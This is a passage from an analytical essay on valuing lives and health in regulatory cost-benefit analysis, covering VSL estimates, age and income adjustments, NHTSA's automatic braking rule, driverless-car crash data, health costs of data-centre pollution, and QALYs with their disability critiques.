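A wage premium can reveal a worker's preferences only if she knows the danger and could have taken another job. Few people know the death rate in their trade to the nearest 1 in 100,000, but the usual reply is that they don't need to. As Trottenberg and Rivkin point out, a roofer who knows that his foreman insists on harnesses may judge his own risk better than a researcher with national averages for roofers. In that case the error is in the researcher's data, and random errors of that kind weaken the measured link between risk and pay, which makes the estimated VSL too low.

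The assumption of free choice is harder to defend. In a town with one large employer, workers may take a dangerous job for no extra pay because the alternative is no job. Economists answer that the method requires only enough mobile workers to force employers to compete. There are probably enough in the American labour market as a whole but not in some parts of it, where the wage premium partly measures bargaining power. Studies of people who change jobs only partly solve this problem, since a worker who has just been laid off may be unable to bargain about safety.

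Selection is also a problem, because the people who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs, and the rest of the population, which the agency wants to protect, may value safety more. All these problems, except where workers exaggerate a danger, suggest that the estimated VSL is too low.

### Results that never reach a journal

Publication bias, by contrast, raises the average published estimate above the average of all the estimates researchers find. Economic theory predicts that dangerous jobs pay more, so a researcher who finds no premium, or a negative one, tends to suspect the data and try another version of the equation. Journals are also less likely to publish null results.

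In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), his review of the 2023 US guidance, Viscusi writes that publication bias may have inflated estimates based on older job-risk data by 70 to 80%. At 80%, a true value of $5 million would be published as $9 million. He considers studies that use the census of workplace deaths much less vulnerable to this bias and wants every agency to rely on them alone. He rejects surveys for valuing the risk of death because he considers their publication bias "rampant".

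Viscusi is defending a literature that he largely wrote, but the data support his argument that better risk measures should produce fewer odd results for researchers to hide. It is less clear that the official figures are free of publication bias. Viscusi warns that choosing each paper's "best" estimate introduces its own bias, and Trottenberg and Rivkin generally used the version of the equation that each paper's author seemed to prefer. On the other hand, they dropped the two highest results. Nobody has shown that these choices cancel out, or that the upward bias from publication offsets the downward bias from poorly informed workers.

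### From a fall at work to other deaths

Agencies value deaths of every kind using estimates drawn mostly from workplace accidents. The transport department, for example, uses one VSL whatever the nature of the risk. This is reasonable for road deaths, which also result from sudden injuries. Viscusi reports that he and Elissa Gentry compared the workplace and road values in 2015 and found them similar.

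Deaths from illness differ from accidental deaths in at least two ways. A person with cancer may suffer for years before dying, and people will pay extra to avoid that. Viscusi and colleagues found a premium of 20% for bladder cancer and a larger one for cancers of the blood, so a single adjustment would not suit all cancers. But many illnesses come long after the exposure that causes them, and Robinson and colleagues tell analysts to discount for the delay. At 3%, a death twenty years away counts for 55% of a death now, and at 7% for 26%, before any adjustment for rising incomes. The reduction for delay can therefore be several times larger than a cancer premium.

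An analyst could start with the value of a statistical life (VSL) when valuing a death that follows a missed diagnosis by medical software. But none of the evidence behind the VSL comes from a case like this, in which the patient dies of illness, perhaps long after the mistake, and is probably older than the workers in the wage studies.

A single VSL can also be questioned because it does not reflect whether people dread a risk or consented to it. A steelworker accepts a known risk in return for extra pay, whereas a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car neither agreed to the risk nor was paid for it. Many people say they want more protection from dangers that frighten them or that somebody else imposes. Researchers who reviewed such features of risk for the UK government found only limited evidence on how they affect the value of an added year of life, and had to rely largely on studies of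 the value of a prevented fatality.

Someone who believes that people have a right not to face imposed risks could ask for willingness to accept (WTA) instead of willingness to pay (WTP), which would raise the value, perhaps by a lot. Viscusi objects that the large gaps between WTA and WTP in experiments are inconsistent with rational behaviour, and that agencies should insist on WTP unless they can show that a WTA measure is valid. His objection does not settle who holds the right. An agency that cares about consent can count imposed deaths separately and let officials weigh them. The transport department already has a similar rule for infants, disabled passengers and the elderly, under which analysts must not adjust the VSL but must point out who would benefit.

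### Children and old people

Agencies have tried to adjust the value of a statistical life for age more often than for any other characteristic. A child has more years left to live than a pensioner, which suggests a higher value. But children earn no wages, so the only evidence comes from surveys of adults, mostly parents.

In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and cots, proposed to double the VSL for children in its main results. Its final guidance of April 2024 kept the doubling for sensitivity analysis, an alternative calculation that shows how much a result depends on an assumption. For a rule that prevents ten children's deaths, doubling the VSL to $26 million would have raised the benefit from $130 million to $260 million.

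The Commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and gave its reasons in a Federal Register notice (2026). The doubling rested on five articles drawn from four surveys. Some respondents were parents in Milan and Orlando. The surveys covered deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning, and none dealt with dangerous products. Some of the differences between child and adult values were not statistically significant. Robinson, a co-author of the research behind the proposal, had told the Commission that the ratio was uncertain. She also objected that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday.

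These criticisms are sound and show that the factor of two was poorly supported, but they do not show that the right factor is one. The Commission also argued that a uniform value is consistent across government, that courts might strike down rules that relied on the doubling, and that the doubling looked like a way to inflate benefits. The last objection is weaker if the doubling is used only in a sensitivity analysis, which does not change the main result.

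The evidence for adults does not support a uniform value either. Joseph Aldy and Viscusi found in 2008 that workers' VSL rises until mid-life and then falls. Agencies have avoided using lower values for older people since 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency did so for people over 65 in its analysis of an air pollution plan and met a public outcry. Viscusi still favours one value for everybody, for reasons of fairness.

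Analysts who want to account for age can instead multiply the years of life at stake by a value per statistical life year (VSLY), usually derived from the VSL. HHS uses its related value for healthy years only in sensitivity analyses of rules that mainly affect the very young or very old. That seems a sensible compromise because officials can see how much the result depends on age without basing the main estimate on a contested value per year.

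### One value for rich and poor

Because WTP rises with income, using personal VSLs would put a higher value on protecting a wealthy suburb than a poor one. American agencies instead apply the national average to everyone. Thomas Kniesner and Viscusi calculated in 2023 that, with an income elasticity of 1.0, this average is 1.9 times the personal VSL of a worker at the 10th percentile of income and 1.4 times that of a worker at the 25th. If the average is $14.1 million, the personal VSL of the worker at the 10th percentile is about $7.4 million.

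Viscusi calls this a redistribution that most people overlook, but whether it helps the poorer worker depends on who pays. She would pay $74 to cut her risk of death by 1 in 100,000, a reduction the agency values at $141. If her employer's shareholders bear the cost, she gains. If a rule adds $100 to the price of her car for the same reduction, it passes the agency's test but leaves her worse off by her own judgement. A uniform VSL gives each life the same weight, which is fair in one sense, but it can make poor people buy more safety than they want.

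The equal treatment also usually doesn't extend to people in other countries. In its 2022 estimate of the damage from carbon emissions, the Environmental Protection Agency valued American deaths at the American VSL and adjusted the value for income elsewhere. With an income elasticity of 1.0, a death in a country with a tenth of American income counts for about $1.4 million. For an AI system with users around the world, that adjustment could change the estimate more than any dispute over the American figure.

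Outside the VSL, an ordinary analysis counts each dollar equally. The 2023 edition of Circular A-4 offered an alternative called distributional weights, which rest on the idea that an extra dollar means more to a poor person. The weight for an income group was

weight = (group's median income ÷ national median income)^−1.4

If the national median household income is $75,000, a dollar counts as $2.64 for a household with an income of $37,500 and $0.38 for one with an income of $150,000. Suppose a rule costs each richer household $100 and benefits each poorer household by $60, with equal numbers of both. Without weights, the rule has a net cost of $40 per pair of households. With weights, the cost is $38 and the benefit is $158, so the rule has a net benefit of $120 per pair.

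Rich people have a higher WTP for safety but a lower weight, so a rich person's weighted VSL could have been higher or lower than a poor person's. The guidance avoided this by assuming that the VSL rises with income at the same rate as the weights fall, an elasticity of 1.4. Someone with twice the median income then has a VSL 2.64 times that of someone at the median and a weight of 0.38. These multiply to 1, so everyone has the same weighted value.

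Viscusi argues that the evidence does not support this exact offset. If the VSL's income elasticity is 0.6, one of his own estimates, the weighted value for a person with an income of $37,500 is three times that for a person with an income of $150,000. He also objects that economists can estimate how fast one person's extra dollars lose value but have no agreed way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, so the weights reflected the preferences of the officials who chose them. Defenders can correctly answer that counting every dollar equally is also a choice about whose gains matter, though older guidance did not discuss it. But this does not justify 1.4 over any other exponent, and the choice of exponent can reverse a result, as the example shows.

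The weights lapsed with the 2023 edition. Viscusi would keep one part of that edition, the requirement that agencies show who gains and who bears the costs, and would have every agency use the same income groups so that officials could compare rules.

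## Lives saved and lost through automated driving and data-centre pollution

American officials have used the VSL to judge car safety rules for decades. A recent example is the standard for automatic emergency braking that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, adopted in 2024. A car with this system uses a camera, radar or both to detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and brakes if the driver has not. Congress had ordered such a standard in 2021, so NHTSA's analysis could influence how strict the standard was, but not whether there would be one.

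### Automatic braking: from crashes to dollars

NHTSA's May 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, starts with the crashes that better braking might prevent. Rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 Americans in 2019. NHTSA counted only crashes between two light vehicles in which the rear one was going straight at less than 90 miles an hour, and these killed an average of 394 people a year. For pedestrians, it counted crashes in which the front of a single vehicle going straight hit someone, and these killed about 2,500 people a year.

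NHTSA estimates that the standard would save at least 362 lives, 238 of them pedestrians, and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries over the lifetime of one year's new vehicles. Once every car on the road complied, the yearly saving would be about the same, so the standard would then prevent about 31% of the rear-end deaths and just under 10% of the pedestrian deaths each year.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, reports larger figures, with automatic braking cutting rear-end crashes by 50% and pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. But IIHS measured the effect of having the system at all, while NHTSA assumed that every new car would have some version anyway and counted only the gain from a stricter standard. NHTSA's assumption has proved largely accurate. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20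 manufacturers have now fitted the system to nearly all the vehicles that their voluntary pledge covered. But the pledge only required braking at low speeds, and most deaths happen above 25 miles an hour.

Analysts next price the injuries. Police officers grade injuries roughly, by what they can see at the roadside, so analysts convert the police grades to a medical scale from 1 (minor) to 5 (critical). They do this by multiplying the number of people at each police grade by a set of shares that NHTSA developed, as described in *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026) from FMCSA, the US regulator of lorries and buses. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2011) then values each medical level as a fraction of the VSL. For example, a moderate injury counts as 0.047 of a death, or $545,000 at the department's VSL of $11.6 million for 2020.

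NHTSA used its own injury values, which also cover costs such as medical treatment and do not match the department's fractions exactly:

| Worst injury | People | Department's fraction of the VSL | NHTSA's value per person | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 20,538 | 0.003 | $66,071 | $1.36 billion |
| Moderate | 2,976 | 0.047 | $504,776 | $1.50 billion |
| Serious | 689 | 0.105 | $2,172,806 | $1.50 billion |
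| Severe | 94 | 0.266 | $3,825,873 | $0.36 billion |
| Critical | 24 | 0.593 | $6,414,626 | $0.15 billion |
| Death | 362 | 1.000 | $11,937,313 | $4.32 billion |
| All | | | | $9.19 billion |

Injuries account for slightly more than half of the benefit. Using the department's fractions and VSL would reduce the total by 15%, to $7.8 billion.

Buyers pay for the system when they buy the car, but the safety benefits come over the years they drive it, so discounting reduces the $9.19 billion to $7.61 billion at 3% and $6.18 billion at 7%. NHTSA assumed that all new vehicles would need better software, for $282 million a year, and that 5% would also need an extra radar, for $72 million. GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, puts the total cost at about $23 per vehicle. The net benefit is $7.3 billion at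 3% and $5.8 billion at 7%.

Few disputes about the VSL could reverse this result. At 7% the benefits are more than 17 times the costs, so the standard would break even by saving only 21 lives and preventing 1,400 injuries. The cost per vehicle matters more. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, surveyed its members and reported extra costs of $200 to $4,200 per vehicle. On NHTSA's totals the standard breaks even at about $400 per vehicle at 7% and $490 at 3%, so it would pass at $200 and fail badly at $4,200.

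NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a November notice with the same title as the rule, responds that much of the carmakers' $4,200 estimate covers head-up displays and lidar (laser sensors), which the standard does not require. NHTSA had also tested a case in which half of all vehicles needed a new radar, which would raise the yearly cost to about $1 billion, still far below the benefits. The carmakers' estimate therefore does little to weaken the case for the rule unless many vehicles also need new brakes or sensors. Volkswagen says they do, and NHTSA denies it.

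The Alliance's point about harm was stronger. A car that brakes for no reason may cause the car behind to hit it, and the Alliance asked NHTSA to estimate how many such crashes the standard would cause. The agency gave no estimate in its reply on costs, though the standard does include two tests for false braking, which should limit the problem.

### A delay and what it might cost

Carmakers sued over the automatic emergency braking standard in January 2025, and the court has had the case on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites early tests of 2025 models, which show that current systems still have trouble avoiding contact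 at high speed and in poor light. Two years earlier the agency had been more optimistic, pointing out that the share of vehicles that stopped in every run of one 43-mile-an-hour IIHS test rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 models.

By the 2024 estimates, two more model years without the standard would result in up to 724 extra deaths over those vehicles' lifetimes and a loss of $12 billion to $15 billion in net benefits. These are upper limits, because some carmakers will comply early. They also assume that the systems would work as well as NHTSA expected, but 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, where the agency now reports problems. If the systems work less well than it expected, both the original benefit and the loss from delay are smaller. NHTSA is now asking the public for data on false braking, so its next analysis may be able to account for it.

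Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), called the delay unnecessary. The group found the decision especially "confounding" because the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

### Driverless cars: many miles, few deaths

To value the safety of driverless cars, an analyst has to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers in similar places. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, summarises two studies by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 80% below the human benchmark for crashes with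 a reported injury and 55% below it for crashes reported to the police. The second covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly.

Human drivers do not report every minor crash, while American operators of driverless cars must report theirs to the government, so researchers have to adjust the human figures before comparing them. Insurance claims avoid some of this problem because people who suffer damage have a reason to claim. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a claims study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers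 of the newest cars, many of which brake automatically, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Analysts making projections for the 2030s should use the newer cars as the baseline, though so far the choice makes little difference.

Waymo's staff took part in all three studies, but two different kinds of data both show large reductions. These results do not apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared operators in San Francisco. Waymo had about 14 crashes per million miles, while Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its taxi service, had about 60, well above the human benchmark.

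Analysts cannot calculate a crash rate for an operator that does not publish its mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crashes instead. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them at junctions, and driverless cars have 20 over the same distance, 3 of them at junctions. A researcher can calculate that the junction share is 30% for human drivers and 15% for driverless cars without knowing any mileage. The share would also be 15% if driverless cars had 200 crashes, 30 of them at junctions, so the method shows where the cars do relatively well but not whether they are safer.

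Estimates of lives saved are much weaker than estimates of crashes avoided because deaths are rare. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that a few million miles are enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor crashes, while severe crashes need many more. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Suppose a driverless fleet covered 200 million miles, the distance Waymo had reached by February 2026, without a death. At the average rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 2.4 deaths over that distance, and would have none about 9% of the time. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the fleet's true rate could still be as high as 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human average.

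How soon the data can show that driverless cars are safer than the average human driver depends on how much safer they are. If they cut the death rate by 80%, 400 million miles would probably be enough, and Waymo would cover that distance by about spring 2027 at its early-2026 pace. A fleet that cut the rate by 20% would need more than five billion miles for a 50% chance of showing it. City taxis also drive few miles on the fast rural roads where many people die, so the average human death rate is a poor benchmark for them. Someone also has to decide whether to count a death when a speeding driver hits a driverless car stopped at a red light.

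Suppose driverless cars take over 1% of American driving, or about 33 billion miles a year. Human drivers would cause roughly 400 deaths over that distance. At a VSL of $14.2 million, cutting those deaths by 80% is worth $4.5 billion a year, and cutting them by 20% is worth $1.1 billion. Both figures assume each driverless mile replaces an average mile driven by a human. If passengers switch from trains and buses, or travel more because driverless taxis are cheap, the gain is smaller and could become a loss.

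### Data centres: from electricity to early deaths

The power stations that supply data centres emit sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which travel long distances and shorten lives, mostly through heart and lung disease. In *Health-Informed Computing*, first posted as *The Unpaid Toll*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimate that growing demand for AI and other computing will push the yearly health cost of American data centres above $20 billion in 2028. Deaths usually account for nearly all the value in estimates of this kind. If they do here, $20 billion corresponds to about 1,400 deaths a year at a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million.

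The analyst starts with the electricity that data centres use and works out which power stations supply it and what they emit. An air-quality model then predicts how much the emissions raise pollution in each county. A standard formula turns that rise into deaths:

deaths = population × death rate × (1 − e^(−β × Δ*C*))

Here Δ*C* is the rise in fine particles and β measures how strongly the death rate responds to it. Suppose a county has a million adults, of whom 1% die each year, and power for data centres adds 0.05 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. If a rise of 10 micrograms increases the death rate by 8%, β is 0.0077, and the extra pollution causes about 3.85 deaths a year, valued at $55 million.

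Each step adds uncertainty. Estimates of the effect of 10 micrograms from large American studies range from roughly 6% to 12%, which in this county means $41 million to $80 million. Researchers get these percentages by following people in cleaner and dirtier places for many years, and they have to adjust for smoking and poverty, which also differ between places. They then apply the results to changes in pollution so small that no study could detect their effect directly. Most of the people who die are old, so valuing lost years of life instead of deaths would give a lower total.

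An analyst's assumption about which power stations will supply a data centre can affect the estimated deaths more than any of the factors above. Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from nuclear plants, which run all the time, and half from coal. An analyst who uses the grid's average emissions will attribute half a unit of coal power to each unit a new data centre uses. In the short run, though, only the coal plants can produce more, so the true figure is a full unit. Over a decade the figure may change again, because the company or the utility may build new plants to meet the demand. If a law caps total emissions from power stations and the cap binds, extra pollution at one plant forces a cut at another, so the data centre moves some deaths from one place to another without adding many.

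A plant's location also affects how much harm it does. The same plant does ten times as much harm upwind of ten million people as upwind of one million. Han and colleagues therefore propose that companies move computing to the places and times where it does the least damage, and report health effects along with energy use.

The $20 billion also isn't directly comparable with NHTSA's $9.19 billion, because NHTSA estimated what one rule would change, while Han and colleagues estimated an industry's whole burden, including that of data centres that store bank records and stream films. A rule that cut the pollution by a tenth would bring about $2 billion a year in benefits, and only part of that would come from AI. A federal analysis might count even less, since the EPA no longer puts money values on fine particles and ozone.

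### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

More data will settle the argument about whether driverless cars save lives, because police record every road death. Death certificates do not attribute deaths to data-centre pollution. Researchers can improve their pollution models, but they will never have a list of victims to check them against, so the estimate of deaths will still come from multiplying several uncertain numbers, however long the data centres run.

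The two technologies also spread their risks differently. Car buyers would pay for better braking, but two thirds of the lives it saved would be pedestrians', which is a good reason to require it by regulation. It would also put the drivers behind at risk without their consent, since they may hit a car that brakes unnecessarily. Driverless taxis put at risk both the passengers who chose to ride and nearby cyclists who had no say.

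In the example above, an 80% reduction cuts deaths from 400 to about 80. The net figure of 320 lives saved doesn't show that some of the 80 people whom driverless cars kill would have lived if humans had done the driving. Most people would accept that trade for themselves before knowing who would be hit, and it seems right to count it as a large gain. But the agency should report the 80 deaths as well as the 320 lives saved, especially if one company's software causes all 80 and could be fixed.

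The case is weaker for pollution, because the people who breathe it do not get a reduction in some other risk in return. Han and colleagues find that the national effect is modest but that households in the most affected counties can bear about seven times the average cost. Spread over some 130 million households, $20 billion is about $150 each, which would make the cost in those counties more than $1,000 a year. Some of these households use AI or have jobs that depend on the data centre, but so do some households in counties with clean air. A local tax on the data centre could compensate its neighbours, but not a family in the next state who live downwind of the power station.

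## Quality-adjusted life years and other measures of health and well-being

Counting deaths is a poor way to judge medical software. A program that detects eye disease early may save a patient's sight without lengthening her life, and a program that misses a cancer may cost one patient thirty years and another only one. Health economists combine both kinds of effect in the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life multiplied by a weight for health. The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for a state that people consider no better than being dead. A person's total is

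QALYs = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ

where *q* is the weight in each year she lives. Someone who lives ten years at 0.8 instead of 0.7 gains 10 × 0.1 = 1 QALY. So does someone who lives one extra year in full health, or two extra years at 0.5. Analysts usually discount later years like any other future benefit, so at 3% the ten-year improvement is worth about 0.85 QALYs today.

### How answers become weights

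Economists get the weights by asking people to make hypothetical choices. In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state, such as walking with a stick in moderate pain, and offers either ten years of it followed by death or a shorter life in full health. The interviewer shortens the healthy life until the person finds it hard to choose. If that happens at seven years, the weight is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. For states so bad that people would rather die at once, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. A person who finds it hard to choose between those twenty years and six healthy years gives the state a weight of (6 − 10) ÷ 10, or −0.4.

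The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The person chooses between staying in the health state for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills her. If she finds the two options equally good when the treatment has an 85% chance of success, the weight is 0.85. Most people dislike gambling with their lives, so this method usually gives higher weights than the time trade-off. The weights therefore partly reflect attitudes to risk or to time, as well as health.

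Researchers can't run such interviews for every patient's condition, so they describe health with a short questionnaire. The most common is the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 3,125 possible states. A table called a value set converts each state into a weight. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains that the table starts at 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem, depending on its level. If it subtracted 0.05 for slight difficulty in walking and 0.12 for moderate pain, a patient with only those two problems would score 0.83.

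For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Donna Rowen and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults, mostly by video call. Each person valued ten health states by time trade-off. The interviews covered 102 of the 3,125 possible states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. The worst state has a value of −0.567.

This value set has already changed decisions about medicines in England. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, had long relied on a table based on interviews from 1993. In *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) offered a newer table in which only 5.1% of states were worse than dead, compared with more than a third in the old one. But a review for the health department criticised some of the interviews, and NICE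 did not adopt it. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) report in *EQ-5D population norms for England* that NICE switched to the 2026 table on 27 August. They scored the same survey answers with both newer tables and found similar averages for the whole population. Among people who called their health very bad, the average was 0.243 with the 2026 table and 0.313 with the 2017 one, and there is no outside standard to show which is right.

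In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) reran the models behind 39 past NICE decisions to estimate the effect of the switch. The QALY gain from cancer treatments rose by 12.5% on average. For non-cancer treatments that improve life without lengthening it, the gain fell by 37.5%, which raised the cost of each QALY by 61%. Both changes occur because the new table gives higher weights to most health states, especially severe ones. If the weight of a severe state rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and that of a mild one from 0.8 to 0.85, an extra year in the severe state is worth 0.5 QALYs instead of 0.3, but a year of relief that moves a patient from severe to mild is worth 0.35 instead of 0.5.

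### A threshold and a money value

Health services and regulators put a price on the QALY for different purposes, and their prices are far apart. A health service mostly wants to know which treatments give the most health for its budget. It calculates

cost per QALY gained = (cost of new treatment − cost of old) ÷ (QALYs with new − QALYs with old)

and compares the result with a threshold. If a drug costs £48,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds 1.6 QALYs, each QALY costs £30,000. NICE now applies a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 to medicines and other products that go through its technology appraisals. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that NICE had never formally raised it since its foundation in 1999. NICE expects the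 change to let it approve three to five more medicines a year.

The threshold is a rule for sharing out a budget. When the NHS buys an expensive drug, it has less to spend on hip operations or nurses, so a drug that costs more per QALY than the care it displaces reduces the nation's health. Ministers agreed to the rise as part of a trade deal, not because of evidence that displaced care had become less effective. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) sets out the power they gave themselves to direct NICE on the standard threshold. Unless the NHS gets more money to match, some of the funding will come from other patients' care.

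In a regulatory impact analysis (RIA), the analyst wants to know what better health is worth to the people who gain it, so that she can compare it with costs to businesses or consumers. HHS, the US health department, derives this value from the value of a statistical life (VSL). It assumes that the typical person in the VSL studies was 40 and that her VSL is the total value of her remaining years. Kearsley divides the department's VSL of $14.1 million by the discounted number of those years to get the value of a statistical life year (VSLY). He calculates the value per QALY the same way, but first weights each future year by the average health of people of that age.

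| From age 40, 2026 values | Life years | QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 40.7 | 33.6 |
| Total after discounting at 3% | 23.1 | 19.5 |
| Value of each at 3% | $611,000 | $726,000 |
| Total after discounting at 7% | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| Value of each at 7% | $1,030,000 | $1,205,000 |

A QALY is worth more than a life year because the average person is not in full health, so the $14.1 million is divided among fewer QALYs than life years. The higher discount rate raises both values because it reduces the number of discounted QALYs and life years. Both values are also uncertain because the VSL is uncertain. At a 3% discount rate, the department's range for a QALY is $339,000 to $1.1 million.

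Robinson and colleagues tell HHS analysts to look first for studies of what people would pay to avoid the illness, and to use QALYs only if there are none. Suppose an illness lowers a patient's quality-of-life weight by 0.1 for six months. The loss is 0.05 QALYs, or $36,300 using the value per QALY at a 3% discount rate. The analyst can then add costs that the patient does not bear, such as treatment paid for by an insurer and care from relatives.

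The American value is more than ten times NICE's threshold. Higher American incomes explain part of the gap, but most of it comes from the difference in purpose. The NHS would soon run out of money if it paid $726,000 for every QALY on offer, even if patients would pay that much for small improvements. An analyst who used NICE's threshold to value the benefits of an AI safety rule would therefore greatly understate them. HM Treasury has used a separate figure of £70,000 per QALY, in 2020–21 prices, for government appraisal in general.

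### Age, adding up and the choice of judges

Replacing the VSL with a value per year makes an old person's death count for less. In the earlier example of a county with extra pollution from data centres, 3.85 deaths were valued at $55 million. If each victim lost ten years, the VSLY at 3% reduces that to about $20 million. Supporters think this is right, because a measure that ignores the years lost would treat a death at 90 like a death at 9. Critics consider it age discrimination. They can also point out that a constant value per year implies a VSL that falls steadily with age, whereas workers' VSL peaks in mid-life.

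Adding QALYs across people is also controversial. Ten people who gain 0.1 QALYs each count the same as one person who gains a full QALY, though many people would rather help the one. Cheng and colleagues cite recent critiques that question whether hypothetical trade-offs allow any comparison between people, since one person's 0.7 may not mean the same as another's. Defenders reply that anyone setting a public budget has to compare patients, and that QALYs at least ignore income, while willingness to pay (WTP) gives rich people more weight. This is a good reason to use QALYs to allocate health care, but a weaker defence of the American value per QALY, which comes from WTP, although the department does apply one value to everyone.

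The weights come from the general public, most of whom have never lived in the health states they judge. *Disability and Health State Utility Values* argues that no evidence shows nondisabled people can report disabled people's experience accurately, and that a survey of the whole public gives a minority little influence over the result. The usual defense of public weights is that the public pays for the health service and anyone may fall ill.

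Patients often rate their own lives higher than outsiders do, partly because they adapt. But using their weights instead of the public's would not always help them. Suppose the public gives paralysis of the legs a weight of 0.5, while people who live with it give it 0.8. With the patients' weight, a treatment that adds ten years to a paralysed person's life is worth 8 QALYs instead of 5. But curing or preventing ten years of paralysis is worth only 2 QALYs instead of 5. A safety regulator who adopted patients' weights would therefore place a lower value on preventing disabling accidents.

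### Disabled patients and American law

The charge that QALYs discriminate mainly concerns extra years of life. A drug that adds ten years of life produces 10 QALYs for a patient in full health, but 5 for a patient whose weight is 0.5 because of a disability that the drug does not affect. The National Council on Disability, a US federal advisory body, concluded in a report that there was enough evidence of discriminatory effects to warrant concern.

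Two studies appear to disagree about how much QALYs disadvantage disabled patients. Ma, Neumann and colleagues, in *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, looked at published analyses of arthritis, diabetes and kidney disease. In 9 of 11, the disabled group had the larger QALY gain or the better cost-effectiveness. This is plausible because patients in worse health often have more to gain from treatment. *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2024) models a hypothetical drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys muscle. The drug delayed the disease equally for five-year-olds who could still walk and thirteen-year-olds who could not, but even at a threshold of $150,000 per QALY, its highest cost-effective price was 98% lower for the older group.

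At a threshold of $100,000 per QALY or less, the drug was not cost-effective for the older group even if it was free, because caring for them during the extra time cost more than the value the analysis placed on the QALYs they gained. This result depends on the choices to give those years a low weight and to count the cost of care against the drug. Ma and colleagues show that QALYs do not always count against disabled patients, but their finding offers little reassurance to those who need a treatment to stay alive.

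American law bans some uses of QALYs. The Social Security Act's *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research* (2010) forbids Medicare, the public insurer for older and some disabled people, from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers or pays. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 applies a similar ban to Medicare's drug price negotiations. HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) covers organisations that receive federal health money, such as hospitals and state programmes. They may not deny people services or give them unequal access by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Final Rule*, HHS chose not to list the allowed methods.

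Some members of Congress want a wider ban. In February 2024 the House voted 211 to 208 to extend the ban to all federal health programmes, but the bill did not become law. Its successor, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, had not moved beyond committee by June 2026. Meanwhile, a proposed policy would tie American drug prices to prices abroad. Copenhagen Economics' *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (2026) points out that Medicare would then rely on prices that other governments set with QALYs.

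None of these laws stops an agency from using QALYs in an RIA, and HHS published its 2026 value per QALY while the laws were in force. So American officials may use QALYs to estimate the health benefits of a rule on diagnostic AI, but Medicare cannot refuse to pay for the same AI because its cost per QALY exceeds a limit.

Several measures try to avoid the objection about disability. The best known is the equal value of life years gained, which the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, reports beside the QALY. Healthcare Economist (2023) explains the difference by splitting the QALY gain into two parts:

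QALY gain = (*Q*₁ − *Q*₀) × *S*₀ + *Q*₁ × (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

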